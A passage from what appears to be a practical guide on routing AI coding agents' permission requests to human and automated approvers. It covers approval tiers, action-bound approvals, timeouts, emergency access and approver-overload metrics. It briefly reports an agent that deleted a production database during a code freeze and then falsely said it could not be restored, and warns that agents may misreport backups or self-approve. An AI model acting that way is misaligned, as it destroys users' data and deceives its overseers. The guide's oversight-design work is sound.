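| One command outside the sandbox | Automated reviewer. The developer, if it refuses or if the command sends something to other people | 15 minutes for the developer | One run | The agent does other work | Nobody sees a harmful command that the reviewer allows |
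| A standing rule | Lead | End of the next working day | 30 days | The agent asks each time | The lead can't foresee everything the rule will cover |
| A credential or cloud role | Lead, for roles on a list the security owner has checked. Otherwise the security owner | 30 minutes for the lead, 2 hours for the security owner | One hour | A narrower role from the list | The lead has the same deadline as the developer |
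| Access to production | Lead. The security owner too, if the team can't undo the change | 30 minutes, or 2 hours if both must answer | One change | Wait, or use emergency access if customers can't use the service | The lead may just follow the developer's account |
| A change to the controls | Security owner | End of the next working day | At most 30 days | The old settings stay | The security owner may not see what the limit is blocking, and a slow answer encourages people to bypass it |

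The lead approves standing rules because a good one can go into the settings that all eight developers share, which fits Wu and colleagues' advice to agree on permissions as a team. The team also needs a scheduled script to delete expired rules, because Claude Code keeps a saved rule until somebody removes it.

Some companies already divide requests roughly like this. *Running auto mode in production* (Vorwerck, 2026) describes an engineer at Nuro, a self-driving technology company, who built a prototype that approved the routine 90% of actions automatically and sent sensitive ones to a person in Slack. A cloud engineer at Gusto turns the automated reviewer off for production infrastructure and checks each action by hand. A manager at Garner Health does not let the reviewer approve messages to other people. Anthropic published these accounts to promote its product, and they show that teams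 can work this way but not that doing so is safer.

*A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* (2026) warns that coarse categories block safe actions, while very fine ones are hard to maintain. A classifier will also put some requests in the wrong category. The team can limit the damage by denying the agent's everyday credentials access to production, so that a misrouted production command fails with a permission error.

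### What the approver needs to see

A request for production access might look like this.

| Field | Example | Where it comes from |
|---|---|---|
| Exact action | Run one named repair script, once, on the billing database | The system that will run it |
| Effect | Changes 18,400 invoice rows and deletes none | A trial run on a copy of the database |
| Reason | The ticket for last night's failed migration | The developer |
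| Origin | The developer, the agent identity and the session | The login system |
| Way to undo it | Restore the copy taken at 10:05, which takes 12 minutes | A test restore |
| Expiry | The run must start within 15 minutes of approval, and access closes after an hour | The team's policy |

The agent supplies none of these fields in its own words. It can add an explanation, but the approver should see that separately, after the facts, because it may be wrong. UT Austin's slides describe a case from July 2025 in which an agent on the coding platform Replit erased a live database during a code freeze, then told the user that nobody could restore it, though the restore worked. An agent could also claim that a backup exists when it doesn't, so the team should test that the change can be reversed before anyone approves it.

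The reason should include something a program can check. Barrett and colleagues recommend a ticket or incident number, so that software can confirm that the ticket exists and concerns the same system.

Practitioners surveyed by Salerno and colleagues look more closely at requests they did not expect. The form could therefore also show whether the team has approved this role before and whether anyone has already refused the request. But nobody has shown that a better form leads to better decisions on agents' requests. Wu and colleagues propose, as a hypothesis for future research, that previewing an action's effects would improve approvals.

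### One yes for one action

Kodathala, Pollishetty and Cargill (2026) propose in *Approve What, Exactly?* that an approval protects an action only if the agent cannot produce the approval itself and the approval is bound to exactly the action that runs.

UT Austin's slides show how to meet the second condition. The system writes the request in a fixed form and computes a digest, a short fingerprint that changes if anyone alters the content. The approval contains that digest, the approver's identity, a 15-minute expiry time and a single-use number. Just before the action runs, the system computes the digest again and rejects the approval if the two digests differ. It also checks that conditions haven't changed since the approver saw them. If the number of unfinished invoices has changed since the trial run, for example, the agent has to submit a new request. After the action runs, the system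 records what actually changed.

A standing rule cannot list every future action, but the lead can still approve an exact rule. If the rule allows the agent to run a particular script, it should also include the script's digest. Otherwise the agent could edit the script and run code the lead never saw.

To meet the first condition, the approver has to answer through an account or device the agent cannot use. Barrett and colleagues suggest requiring confirmation on a secured phone for very risky operations. In their design, the phone belongs to the requester and a second person approves separately, but a lead could also answer on a secured phone. *EP Authorization Receipts* (2026), an Internet-Draft and not yet a standard, would have the approver sign each exact action with a key only they hold.

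The billing team's system should refuse to run an action until it has stored the approval. TYPO3's *Fail-closed approval audit and turn binding* (2026) describes a fault in agent software for TYPO3, a web publishing system. If the software failed to save an approval, it logged a warning and carried on, so a destructive action could run with no record of who had approved it.

### The migration, request by request

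The package download is a single command, so the automated reviewer decides within seconds. It approves only the download. The agent then installs the package inside the sandbox, where any installation script has no network access. The package could still be malicious, and nobody on the team has looked at it.

The request for a rule covering every `python` command goes to the lead, who refuses it because it would let the agent run any script outside the sandbox. The agent only needs to read the half-changed tables, and the security owner's list includes a read-only role for that database. The lead approves that role for an hour and lets the sandbox connect only to the database's address. The agent can then run its inspection scripts inside the sandbox without asking each time. A script could read customers' details, but it couldn't change them or upload them to another server.

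The administrator role is not on the list, so that request goes to the security owner. The role can delete backups and change other people's access, neither of which the repair needs, so the security owner refuses and points to a narrower role on the list that can change tables. Because that role reaches production, the lead must approve both the role and the exact repair script. The lead checks that there is enough time before the monthly accounts run and approves running the script once.

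If the lead takes 10 minutes to review the read-only role, the security owner 25 to review the administrator role and the lead another 15 to review the repair, the agent waits 50 minutes. The database stays half changed in the meantime. A developer approving alone might have taken one minute. Half of the wait was for a role the agent never needed, and the team could avoid that delay next time by listing the approved roles in the agent's instructions.

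### When the usual approver can't answer

The lead also runs agents, and a named deputy, one of the senior developers, answers those agents' requests that would otherwise go to the lead. Barrett and colleagues warn that engineers may not feel able to refuse a suspicious request from a manager. They suggest letting engineers pass the approval to a security team afterwards, or having someone independent audit a share of such approvals. The billing team's security owner could recheck one in five of the deputy's approvals. This would take some of the security owner's time, and the deputy may still give in to the lead on the other four.

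If the lead is away, the request passes to the deputy halfway through the time limit. If neither answers in time, the system refuses the request, in line with UT Austin's rule that an operator's absence never counts as permission. The deputy can answer an unanswered request but cannot overturn the lead's refusal, because developers would then learn to ask whoever is more lenient. The system must therefore keep timeouts separate from refusals, as OpenAI's automated reviewer does by sending the agent a message that a timeout alone does not prove the action unsafe. The drawbacks are that the agent sits idle while it waits and a second person's work gets interrupted.

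Sending prompts to a phone could prevent some timeouts. Anthropic's *Channels reference* describes an experimental Claude Code feature that can relay permission prompts to a chat service, where a user can answer remotely. A team that wanted the lead to answer would have to make sure the channel accepted replies only from the lead's account.

At night, requests for new roles or production access wait until morning. Much overnight work needs neither. Vorwerck describes an agent at Nuro that ran from 10 p.m. to 5 a.m. and left three pull requests for people to review. But an agent that does need approval could stop minutes after it starts and sit idle until morning. Before they leave, developers can reduce this risk by requesting any access the agent will need.

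If customers can't use the service, waiting for approval may do more harm than acting. Google (2024) requires a second person's approval for its most critical services even in an emergency, except when staff have locked themselves out of the systems they need to fix. A team of nine can't always reach a second person at 3 a.m., so the on-call developer should phone the lead, then the deputy, and can open an emergency role alone if neither answers within ten minutes. Opening the role alerts the security owner. The role closes after an hour and cannot delete logs or backups. The agent can suggest commands, but the developer runs each one.

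The team then reviews every use of emergency access at its weekly meeting. Google usually leaves these reviews to teams too, because colleagues have enough context to notice unnecessary access, according to Barrett and colleagues. Repeated emergency access for the same task also suggests that the team lacks a safer tool for it. The rule's drawback is that one tired person may hold considerable power for an hour, and the review happens too late to prevent any damage.

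A busy lead might also have their own agent summarise requests and draft the replies. Agents can collect facts, but they must not submit the decision, in line with Manji's remedies at Bashi AI. The lead answers on the phone and records one fact they looked up themselves. This adds a minute to each request, or ten minutes a day for ten requests, and the lead loses a convenient shortcut.

A team of two has no deputy, and probably no security owner. Each developer can approve the other's requests for roles, production access and changes to the controls. When one is away, the other can make reversible changes alone and have them reviewed later, but irreversible ones, such as deletions, wait until the colleague returns, even if that takes two weeks. Two people who work closely together may share blind spots, so it could be worth paying an outside engineer to check their roles and settings every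 few months.

### How many requests each person gets

Suppose each developer's agent takes 500 actions a day. If 7.2% of them reach the edge of the sandbox, as in OpenAI's snapshot, the eight agents make 288 requests a day. Assume 276 are for single commands, eight of which send something to other people. The other 12 are for four standing rules, four roles (three of them on the list), three production changes and one change to the controls. Apart from the 7.2%, these figures are invented.

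| Who answers | Requests a day | Time for each | Time a day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Automated reviewer | 268 | Seconds | No human time |
| The eight developers together | About 9 | 1 minute | 9 minutes |
| Lead | 10 | 5 minutes | 50 minutes |
| Security owner, from this team | 2 | 10 minutes | 20 minutes |
| Security owner, from all ten teams | 20 | 10 minutes | 3 hours 20 minutes |
| Lead, if every request went to the lead | 288 | 5 minutes | 24 hours |

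About one of the developers' nine requests will have been refused by the automated reviewer, with no way for the agent to work around the refusal. The table leaves out irreversible production changes, which should be rare and would need approval from both the lead and the security owner.

If every request went to the lead, the lead could answer only 96 in an eight-hour day, leaving 192 unanswered. To keep up, the lead would have to answer one every 100 seconds and do nothing else. With one hour a day for approvals, each request would get 12.5 seconds. The 12 that need careful thought would be hard to notice among 276 single commands. Every agent would also stop whenever the lead was busy, so an hour-long meeting would leave 36 requests waiting.

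The lead would probably miss more as the day went on, as Anthropic's testers did after 50 or more prompts. At one request every 100 seconds, the lead would pass 50 in less than an hour and a half. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) argues that a system that sends its reviewer five hundred actions a day can be less safe than one that sends five, because the reviewer tires. Requiring the lead's approval for everything could therefore protect the team less than requiring it for ten requests a day.

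The proposed flow would also reach its limit if agents' work grew to 2.4 times these figures. The security owner would then spend the whole eight-hour day on approvals and the queue would keep growing, while the lead would spend two hours. Hiring another security owner would help, but adding more roles to the list may be cheaper.

### What has evidence and what is judgement

The support for these rules varies a lot.

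| Part of the flow | Basis |
|---|---|
| Automated reviewer for single commands | Evidence from tests with planted commands, mostly run or commissioned by vendors |
| Sorting requests by consequence | Practice at Google and among Anthropic's customers, with no comparison of outcomes |
| Access that expires | Practice at Google. Groll's data also suggest that reviewers rarely remove old permissions |
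| Binding an approval to one action | Engineering logic. Kodathala and colleagues tested it with simulated approvers and language models, not people |
| Review after emergency access | Practice at Google |
| Lead for some requests, security owner for others | Judgement |
| Deputies, time limits and the rules for two people | Judgement, except that refusing when nobody answers is established design advice |

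The row on choosing between the lead and the security owner is the weakest, and that choice matters most to the people involved. A team should treat the row as a first guess and test it on the team's own requests.

### Does the approver add anything?

*Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) warns that reviewers can be overloaded long before anything visibly fails, so the team shouldn't wait for an incident to find out whether its approvers help. Four measures would let it find out earlier.

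| Measure | How to count it | Sign of trouble |
|---|---|---|
| Refusals upheld | A second person judges a mix of refused and approved requests without seeing the first answer | No refusals in three months, or many that the second person would have approved |
| Seeded test requests caught | The share of planted requests that the approver refuses | The lead catches fewer than one in four |
| Waiting time | The median and the slowest tenth, with timeouts counted separately | Requests often time out |
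| Use of bypass modes | Sessions with checks bypassed, broad standing rules and uses of emergency access | A rise after the team adds an approver |

A refusal that leads to a narrower request should count as a success, since the security owner helped the migration mainly by replacing the administrator role with a smaller one. The second person also has to look at some approved requests, or the team will find needless refusals but miss harmful approvals.

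Seeded requests, like the planted commands in Anthropic's study, measure what the approver misses. The billing team can use them safely because each approval covers one exact action, so approving a request for an action that doesn't exist has no effect. Each test should look like a real request, such as one for a role that is slightly too broad, and should reach the lead as if the developer had already supported it. The team should tell everyone that tests take place, but not when.

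One test a week gives 13 in three months. If the lead catches nine, the 95% confidence interval for the true catch rate runs from about 42% to 87%. That is too wide to compare two good approvers, but it may be narrow enough to decide whether to keep one. In the earlier cost test with harm of $100,000, a second approver had to catch about 24% of what the developer missed to be worth the cost. If the lead catches only one or two of the 13, the team should change what the lead sees, reduce the number of requests or choose somebody else.

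Waiting times and the use of bypass modes show how much the approvals burden developers. Trębacz and colleagues report that OpenAI monitors how often agents ask, how often its reviewer refuses, how much delay the reviewer adds and how often users overrule it. Most of these figures can come from the agents' logs. If an administrator disables bypass mode, developers who find the lead too slow may turn to broad standing rules or declare more emergencies, so the team has to track bypass use, standing rules and emergencies together. If requests to the lead fall by half while emergency access doubles, the extra approval has mostly moved the risky work to where the lead can't see it.
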